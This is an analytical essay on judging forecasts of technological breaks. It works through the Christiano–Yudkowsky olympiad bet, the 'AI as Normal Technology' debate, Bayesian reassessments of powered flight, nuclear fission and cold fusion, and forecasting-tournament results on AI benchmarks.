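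The easiest way to check for special pleading is to apply the same form of argument to a different subject. A person who accepts "it has never happened" as decisive against one new technology should also accept it against the new technologies they like. Someone who trusts a five-step argument about AI should consider whether they would trust a five-step argument about the economy from a stranger.

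**Disinterested scrutiny** is the hardest test to apply, because the people who know most usually have a stake. In the forum thread, one commenter said that worried researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. Others replied that the study had chosen its sceptics because they disagreed, and that the sceptics' good forecasting records came from political questions settled within months.

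Both points affect how strongly a failure to persuade counts against an argument. Suppose neutral readers accept 60% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. Persuading them triples the odds that the argument is sound, and failing to persuade them halves those odds. If the readers were chosen for their scepticism and accept only 15% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, persuading them still triples the odds, but failing lowers them by only about a tenth. Debating skill is a poor substitute for either result, since a practised advocate has an answer to every objection a newcomer raises, whether or not the claim is true.

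A claim that fails these tests may still be true, but until it does better a forecaster should leave it near its base rate.

### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

Christiano began at 4%. He then considered how a very impressive program would do in each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, and judged gold unlikely in four, difficult but possible in four, and quite possible in two. He also noticed that solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold. He settled on 8% for gold and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and that he would have to think more before going higher.

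A gold medal would therefore double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, and the lack of one would reduce them by about 9%. Christiano proposed that the two men's credibility should change in the same proportions. One reader thought this far too strong, because neither had spent long on the question, and suggested an increase of about 5% instead of 100%. Christiano largely agreed, accepting that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thought and was an imperfect test of their theories.

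He also wrote down how his wider forecasts would change, so he passed the third test more clearly than most AI forecasters have. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. By the averaging rule, four contests without gold should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%.

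In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold level. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same conditions as the students: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reached the same level, and both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. The prediction market on the question resolved Yes, with Christiano's agreement.

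In a note on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, while the bet itself concerned an AI built before the contest. Because of this difference in wording, a gold-level result in the autumn would have left them arguing about who had won.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but neither man expected gold. Yudkowsky's Brier score on this question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Both were too confident that machines would fail, and the result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, who was less confident. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up, and he had said that gold without solving that problem would change his view somewhat less.

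Christiano had warned in advance that the result of the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. He based his 8% mostly on how hard the problems looked to him, so it was closer to a no-change forecast than to a trend forecast. His own rule about neglected fields was arguably a reason to give a higher probability.

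Yudkowsky's larger claim, that AI will bring a sudden and disastrous break, does better on the test of mechanism than on the test of predictions tied to dates. It has a mechanism, since no earlier technology could redesign itself, and the human case suggests that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. It is weaker on predictions because he expected world output to stay on its ordinary path until the break, so every year of ordinary growth fits his view and the status quo equally well.

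Yudkowsky named events that would count against him because he thought them likelier if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. But their absence is hardly evidence for him, since the status-quo view doesn't expect them either. Christiano offered a bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world was close. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, and found no clear-cut example that would be settled in time.

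A commenter on the bet guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano expected most academics in AI to side with him, but said the imbalance made him uneasy. If the commenter was right, the people with the greatest stake in AI progress were also better informed, and discounting their view as biased would have made the forecast worse.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

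The best-known recent defence of treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, but through people and institutions. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

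*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument that September. A new capability must first become a useful product. Then people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each stage can go only so fast, so even rapid progress in the laboratory reaches the economy slowly. The guide calls this thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim. It adds that readers should not become more sympathetic to the thesis after a disappointing model or more sceptical after a breakthrough.

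That last point is fair if the thesis concerns adoption, because news about capabilities is then evidence about something else. Without that context, it looks like the way of shielding a claim from evidence that critics find in claims of an exception. The thesis must still be supported by evidence about adoption, and that evidence is mixed.

Radiology is one case in favour of the status-quo prior. According to an article in Prospect magazine, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he said it. This is strong evidence against his forecast, although people remember the forecast because it failed.

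The guide's own figures are less conclusive. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign of slow adoption. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which suggests that much of the delay came from users having to pick the model from a menu, and that a redesign could quickly remove that delay.

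The main rival view comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several others. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from both teams, the *AI 2027* team says it expects continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Until then, ordinary growth and employment fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. This prediction can be checked, and it separates them from people who expect the acceleration by 2027, but much less from people who expect it in 2032.

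Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, objected to the first that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that forecasting, unlike chess, offers little reward for extra computation. A forecasting tournament would provide better evidence than either argument, but they gave no date for the prediction, and both the word "meaningfully" and their allowance for human teams with simple automated tools leave room for dispute.

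They have been less definite about what would show them wrong overall. When Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors asked them for their picture of 2035 or 2045, they replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview, and that their own position is as much a prescription as a prediction. Caution about 2045 is reasonable because errors grow with the horizon, but a forecaster can express it with a wide range of outcomes. Nobody can score a prescription, and declining to answer questions they put to their rivals fails the test of equal standards. Kokotajlo's record does partly support their view. By their account, his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was remarkably accurate on the technology, but he conceded that its predictions about social effects had pointed the wrong way.

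The position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better, changed in 2026. The 2025 guide said that the framework would hold even then, because the obstacles lie outside the machine, though a footnote admitted that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement was achieved. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The new wording is more candid but makes the framework a weaker claim, since every technology continues as before until a discontinuity, and Yudkowsky could agree with that.

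Whether AI is a normal technology then depends on how likely the discontinuity is. The earlier reply to the *AI 2027* team had at least ruled something out. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's critique of the original essay, disputes that advanced AI will be adopted slowly and that progress has speed limits, along with four claims about superintelligence and risk.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Thompson (2026) agreed with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's effect on jobs had been slow. He cited average growth, unemployment below 5% and job gains even in occupations that looked vulnerable. He disagreed about danger, because AI can develop harmful abilities that its makers did not foresee. They replied that their argument about misuse had always been separate. It depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new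 ability, and they acknowledged that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adapt. The status-quo forecast relies on that slow adaptation, so its reasoning doesn't apply to misuse. A forecaster should use the slow spread of electricity as a guide to office work and look for another record, such as that of cyberattacks, when forecasting harm.

People's motives for believing either side do not help settle the dispute. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's article is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Others have said that worried researchers enjoy believing they are saving the world. Both claims may be right. Watters (2026) makes a different objection in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, that the label is itself a rhetorical choice. Narayanan and Kapoor have to expect this objection because they call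 their position partly a prescription.

The most useful change in 2026 is a programme of tests announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). A new research organisation will regularly give AI agents long, open-ended research projects to detect early signs of recursive self-improvement. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That favours Kapoor and colleagues' view only slightly, because many people who expect self-improvement within a few years would also have predicted rejection this year. They plan to repeat the exercise with better models, and the results will be more informative if both camps write down their forecasts first. Suppose the camp expecting rapid self-improvement gave a 60% chance that reviewers would accept an agent's paper by the end of 2027, and the other camp gave 10%. An acceptance by then would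 multiply the odds in favour of the first camp's view by 6, and no acceptance would cut those odds by more than half.

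## Applying the tests to powered flight, nuclear energy and cold fusion

People who distrust status-quo forecasts often cite powered flight and nuclear energy, because eminent scientists dismissed both a few years before they arrived. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved cold fusion, producing nuclear fusion in a small glass cell, but other laboratories rejected the claim within months. Neither accepting nor rejecting every claimed exception to the status quo would have given the right answer in all three cases.

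The estimates below use only information available at the time. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the multiplication.

### Powered flight

In late 1901 nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in a machine heavier than air. Laplace's rule gives a 9% chance of success within the next ten years if we count the 102 years since 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley sketched a recognisable aeroplane. It gives 48% if we count only from 1891, when the German engineer Otto Lilienthal began gliding. A no-change forecaster would have chosen the longer record and said 9% or less.

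Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the time, made the fullest case against flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he warned readers not to assume that the twentieth century would produce a flying machine just because the nineteenth had produced so many other wonders. He suggested that flying might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years until somebody proved it impossible. He also argued that the inventions that had changed the world, such as the telegraph, were ones nobody had imagined a century earlier.

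Newcomb's main technical argument was a scaling law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by 2³ = 8 but its wing area by only 2² = 4, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can fly if it goes √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. If drag remains the same fraction of weight, it also needs 41% more power per pound. The law makes large machines harder to fly but sets no fixed limit on their size. In a second article, published in October 1903 and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb himself wrote that a flat surface moving fast enough could bear any weight. His claim about the insect was also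 out of date when he wrote it, because a steam-driven model weighing about 25 pounds, built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

The question was therefore largely about engines, which were improving quickly. When the engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright to a meeting of engineers in Chicago in September 1901, he said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Wright then estimated in his lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), that six horsepower would be enough to fly a man. An engine of that power could weigh 60 pounds by 1901, but fifteen years earlier it would have weighed 360, more than Wright's glider and its pilot together (240 pounds).

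Newcomb's other main objection was that an aeroplane stays up only while moving fast, so its pilot could not stop without falling. He doubted that any inventor had solved this even on paper. Wright had already reported landing his glider at more than 20 miles an hour without injury to himself or the machine.

Newcomb also had a rule of thumb that people almost never solve a problem their predecessors failed to solve, unless somebody discovers a force or material they had not thought of. This has the same weakness as counting calendar years in Laplace's rule. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years, but they had hardly practised. Wright calculated that Lilienthal, who made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

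On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River at launch. Two days later the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to produce a working machine. The writer based this figure on a comparison between inventors and the evolution of birds, and added a condition about the weight and strength of materials that people who quote the editorial usually leave out. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out that the Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. The editorial was mostly a joke at Langley's expense. He had partly invited it by writing in a magazine article, reprinted by the Library of America (2013), that "the great universal highway overhead" was soon to open, when he had flown only models without a pilot.

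The Wright brothers had better evidence, though it was discouraging at first. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift that the published tables implied. According to Aviation Quotations, Wilbur recalled in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In the winter of 1901–02 they built their own testing machines, including a small wind tunnel. They measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees (Wright and Wright, *The Early History of the Airplane*). In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with a new machine, some in a wind of 36 miles an hour.

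Wilbur had set a test for this machine in his 1901 lecture. He said that wings and engines were nearly good enough, and that flying machines would arrive once somebody had solved balance and steering. The 1902 glides met this test, and the result was public. Engineers could already read about the 1901 experiments in Scientific American in February 1902, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*. Wilbur lectured on the 1902 glides in June 1903, and The Henry Ford's *Pamphlet, "Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight," Wilbur Wright, 1903* dates the printed version to August, two months before Newcomb's second article. Only the wind-tunnel tables stayed private, apart from the copies the brothers sent to Chanute.

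| When | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of flight by the end of 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1901 | No flight since 1799 | | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Late 1901 | Lilienthal's glides and Langley's models | 3 | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| December 1901 | Wright's printed lecture and the lighter engines | 2 | 6 to 10 | 38% |
| August 1903 | Printed account of the 1902 glides | 4 | 24 to 10 | 71% |
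| October 1903 | Langley's machine falls into the river | 0.8 | 19 to 10 | 66% |
| Autumn 1903, private | The Wrights' wing tables and working engine | 3 | 58 to 10 | 85% |

Langley's failure should get a ratio near 1 because first full-sized trials often fail, even when the design can be made to work. His pilot also had no flying practice, which the Wrights and Lilienthal had treated as the first requirement.

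A well-read generalist in 1901 could reasonably have given powered flight a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 1910. In *Anticipations*, published that year, H. G. Wells expected a successful aeroplane "very probably before 1950". If "very probably" means 85% and the chance was the same each year, that implies about 30% by the end of 1910. Chanute, one of the best-informed specialists, told the engineers only that there was "some hope" that people would eventually fly for limited purposes. By the summer of 1903, a specialist who had read Wilbur Wright's papers could have estimated 70%.

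Nobody who relied on newspapers could have got that far, even after the first flights on 17 December 1903. Five people besides the brothers saw them. In the spring of 1904 the Wrights invited the Dayton newspapers to a trial, and about a dozen reporters watched the machine run along its track and fail to rise. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* notes that by October 1905 the brothers could stay up for half an hour, but then stopped flying until 1908 while they looked for buyers. *They Wouldn't Believe*, a history of the public reaction, gives Newcomb's authority as one reason Americans dismissed the reports. In January 1906 Scientific American called the flights "fabled". The magazine did not write that there could be "no further doubt" until May 1908, in a passage quoted by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

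### The nuclear chain reaction

By the 1920s physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical fuels. The Evening Post's *Illimitable Power* (1921) reported a professor's claim that controlled atomic energy would be an "illimitable" supply. Wells had gone further in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which aircraft in a 1950s war drop "atomic bombs" that keep exploding for days. A novelist can describe an invention whether or not it is possible, so as evidence of feasibility the book had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

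On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter-century of work on splitting atoms in a talk to the British Association. According to Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned those who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". The wording may be the reporter's.

Rutherford had a good reason. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), and the proton that caused it needed only about 500,000. But nuclei and protons are both positively charged and repel each other, so only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. The experimenters therefore put in 5 × 10¹³ electronvolts for every 1.7 × 10⁷ they got out, about three million times as much,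 and better equipment could not plausibly close that gap.

The argument applied only to bombardment with charged particles. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and nuclei do not repel it because it has no charge. Nature's report of the moonshine speech also calls the neutron a very powerful weapon of research. Rutherford was more careful in a broadcast lecture, where he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes".

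His opinion added little evidence beyond the physics behind it. A 1923 newspaper interview, *The Power of the Atom*, had already described him as doubtful that anyone could tame the atom. He gave much the same answer before and after the discovery of the neutron, so the table below gives his dismissal a likelihood ratio of 1.

A no-change forecaster in 1933 could have counted 37 years without success since the discovery of radioactivity. Laplace's rule then gives a 24% chance of success by the end of 1945. But at least two things were missing: a self-sustaining reaction and enough suitable material to sustain it. If each had an independent 24% chance, the chance of both is about 6%. A specialist could reasonably have said 1% or 2%, but justifying zero would have required a reason to rule out neutrons, which nobody had.

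The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read the newspaper account of Rutherford's speech. He reasoned that if a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could each set off another reaction, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He searched for an element that behaved this way but found none, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any need to keep the patent.

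That same month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is a little over half as heavy as uranium, so the nucleus seemed to have split. In their paper they hesitated to say so because it contradicted everything known in nuclear physics. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that a split should release about 200 million electronvolts, enough for the fragments to show up clearly in a simple detector. Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen in January 1939, and several American laboratories did so within days of hearing the news.

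Whether a chain reaction would follow depended on a simple condition. If each split releases ν neutrons and a fraction p of them go on to split another nucleus, the number of splits changes in each generation by a factor of

k = νp.

Let k be the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In April 1939 a Paris group led by Frédéric Joliot published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working separately at Columbia University, got about two. The modern figure is about 2.5, so at least two neutrons in every five must cause another split to keep the reaction going. If k is 2, about 80 doublings would split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

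Before those counts, the specialists disagreed widely. In recollections published after his death, Szilard said Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to prepare for it. A forecaster who started from Fermi's 10% and gave the neutron counts a likelihood ratio of 4 would have reached 31%.

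A bomb still looked impractical to most physicists. Niels Bohr had realised that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, ran to tens of tons for ordinary uranium. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was about 600 grams.

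The correct figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. The error was less serious than it looks, because critical mass varies with the cube of the distance a neutron travels between collisions, so a 4.4-fold mistake in that distance is enough to produce it. They correctly concluded that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, and they sent that conclusion to the British government in secret.

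| When | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of large-scale release by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | The record, with two steps missing | | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| September 1933 | Rutherford's dismissal | 1 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 1934 to 1938, mostly private | Szilard's idea and his failed searches | 0.8 | 0.8 to 16 | 5% |
| January 1939 | Several laboratories confirm fission | 6 | 4.8 to 16 | 23% |
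| April 1939 | More than one neutron per split | 4 | 19 to 16 | 55% |
| March 1940, secret | Frisch and Peierls's critical mass | 3 | 58 to 16 | 78% |

The ratio of 6 for fission assumes a 60% chance that somebody would have found such a reaction by early 1939 if a large release was possible by 1945, and a 10% chance otherwise. A generalist who read the newspapers in the spring of 1939 could have reached about even odds. A forecaster who assumed no change and ignored the physics would still have said 5%, and would have missed a jump in explosive power equal to thousands of years of earlier progress.

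### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through cells of heavy water, in which deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) replaces ordinary hydrogen. One electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of deuterium. The cells gave off more heat than the chemists could explain, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium.

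Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society and a leading electrochemist, so a generalist had reason to take him seriously. The ceramic superconductors of 1986 and 1987 had also surprised nearly all physicists, which was recent evidence of their overconfidence. A no-change forecaster would have noted that nobody had obtained net energy from controlled fusion and given the claim a probability well below 1%. A generalist might have started at 5%.

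Specialists could say much more because they knew what fusion produces. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, and about half the time they release a neutron. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second and produces nearly 10¹² neutrons a second. That would give anyone standing beside the cell a fatal dose within an hour. The chemists were unharmed, and they reported tens of thousands of neutrons a second, tens of millions of times too few for one watt of heat.

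Theory did not support cold fusion either. Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that the two nuclei in a deuterium molecule fuse at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ a second. Producing one watt from a cubic centimetre of palladium would take about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ fusions a second per pair of nuclei, a rate more than fifty powers of ten higher. Deuterium nuclei in palladium are also normally further apart than in the molecule, which makes fusion even less likely.

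Fleischmann and Pons replied that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process that produced few neutrons. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance that a real effect would behave like this, the missing neutrons would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

| When | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 1989 | Announcement by two respected chemists | | 1 to 20 | 5% |
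| 23 March | Almost no neutrons | 0.1 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Early April | Two laboratories report supporting results | 3 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
| April and May | One withdraws, and critics dispute the radiation data | 0.3 | 1 to 220 | 0.4% |
| May and June | Several expert groups find nothing | 0.05 | 1 to 4,400 | 0.02% |

The supporting results warrant a ratio of only 3 because hundreds of laboratories were trying the experiment, and some were likely to get a false positive. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days after finding that their detector responded to heat. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the Utah chemists' published gamma-ray signal had the wrong shape. In early May a team from the California Institute of Technology told the American Physical Society that it had found no extra heat,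 neutrons or other fusion products. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann had advised on the cells, gave up in June. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that the heat was nuclear.

Supporters answered that the failed experiments had used the wrong palladium, or had not packed enough deuterium into it. This objection was reasonable at first, since materials do vary, but it weakened as better-equipped teams allowed for it. In 2019 a large programme funded by Google reported no evidence of the effect after several years. The early enthusiasm also cost Utah money. Its legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research two weeks after the press conference, and the institute this money funded closed in 1991.

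### Which tests did the work

| Test | Flight, 1903 | Chain reaction, 1939 | Cold fusion, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Lighter engines and wings that the pilot can twist for balance | Neutrons that release more neutrons | An unknown nuclear process |
| Predictions | Balance is the last main obstacle; no date given | Energetic fragments, seen within weeks | Neutrons, almost entirely absent |
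| What would count against it | Gliders that pilots still cannot control | Too few neutrons per split | Supporters blamed failures on the metal |
| Outside scrutiny | Little before 1908 | Passed within weeks | Failed within about three months |

The test of equal standards mattered mainly for the sceptics. Newcomb's rule about problems that earlier generations had failed to solve would have ruled out many later successes, including flight and vaccines against ancient diseases.

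Fission and cold fusion differed in how well their predictions held up to outside scrutiny. The two claims looked alike when first announced, because in both cases chemists used a small experiment to report a nuclear result that physicists had thought impossible. Any well-equipped laboratory could look for what fission implied, and everybody who looked found it, but nobody found the enormous flow of neutrons that cold fusion implied. As the measurements improved, the evidence for fission became clearer and the evidence for cold fusion faded.

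The mechanism test was less reliable. Labs consistently reproduced superconductivity in ceramics while physicists still disagreed about what caused it, so a missing mechanism alone would not have justified rejecting cold fusion. It did mean that the claim rested entirely on the heat measurements, which were delicate. Szilard's 1934 idea of a nuclear chain reaction had a clear mechanism but no known material that could sustain it, and it deserved a low probability until somebody found one.

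Outside scrutiny gave the wrong impression about the Wrights. Between 1905 and 1908 they refused to show their machine without a contract, as a fraud might have done. In 1906, the lack of a public demonstration was weak evidence against them, because inventors would have avoided one whether they had a valuable secret or nothing to show. A careful reader could still have questioned the people who lived near their flying field, dozens of whom had seen them fly.

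### What hindsight and famous quotations leave out

The predictions by Newcomb, the New York Times editorial and Rutherford are famous because they were wrong. Newcomb's 1901 article also describes a little-remembered experiment in which a party funded by Congress went to Texas and tried to bring down rain by setting off explosives in the sky. People ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, but the scientists were right. Books of bad predictions have no reason to include correct dismissals like this one. If experts dismissed 200 proposals and were wrong about two, such a book would contain only the two mistakes.

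The quotations also leave out the conditions on the original claims. Newcomb claimed to have shown that known materials, machines and forces could not carry people "long distances through the air", and he left room for new discoveries. In the original 1903 article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds. In the 1906 reprint he weakened this to "not impossible". His claim was still badly wrong, because in 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages with ordinary materials and a petrol engine. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* already quoted Newcomb as a warning to sceptics.

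Rutherford's remark changed in a similar way. Two days after the speech, New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that the hope of releasing atomic energy had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. Rutherford had shown only that one method would not work. The broader claim persisted, and Science News published *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses* (1936) less than three years before fission was discovered.

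Successful forecasters benefit from the same selection. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* and judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. That record is a much better reason to trust Wells than his line about aeroplanes. But in the same book, Wells could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, thirteen years before German submarines began sinking British warships.

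Hindsight also biases the likelihood ratios. To anyone who knows that the Wrights flew, the 1902 glides look decisive. But by 1903, many promising results had led nowhere. Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound steam machine had lifted itself off its rails in 1894, and he abandoned the work after spending $100,000. Langley's models had flown well, but his full-sized machine did not. A forecaster can limit the bias by asking how often similar evidence had appeared for machines that failed, which is why the table gives the glides a ratio of 4 instead of 40.

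The timing of the evidence matters just as much. For cold fusion, nearly all of it was public within three months, so outsiders could follow the argument almost as fast as the specialists. The Wrights first flew more than four years before most people believed they had. Fission was public from January 1939, but American and British physicists began withholding their results in 1940, and most of the world learned only on 6 August 1945 that the work had succeeded. In both real breaks from the status quo, the people with the best evidence had strong reasons to keep it to themselves, a patent for the Wrights and the war for the physicists.

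Silence from such people is poor evidence that nothing is happening, and occasionally it is evidence that something is. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American and British journals for new work on fission and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

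## Checking status-quo forecasts of AI against results

For AI, several groups of forecasters wrote down their probabilities in advance, which rules out hindsight, and some of the dates have now passed.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, says the tournament rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. Most of its 172 questions, including those on human extinction, are still open, but 38 had answers by mid-2025.

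Four of the 38 concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

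| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for olympiad gold is almost the same as the 8% Paul Christiano had reached on his own a year earlier. The superforecasters' forecast is about a quarter of that.

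Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

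The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology. This lowered their accuracy on AI and raised it on climate technology, and overall the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

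Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited the first algorithm, and others were about slow-moving quantities, which suited the second. People who study each case add some knowledge and some random error, and when little is changing, the error can easily outweigh the knowledge.

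Taking the median of everyone's forecasts removes much of that random error. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the trend algorithm. But a median can't remove an error that most people share, and most participants' forecasts on the AI tests were too low.

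### Other contests, and misses in both directions

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had seen the same error earlier in forecasts of AI test scores that he collected between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that actual scores on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

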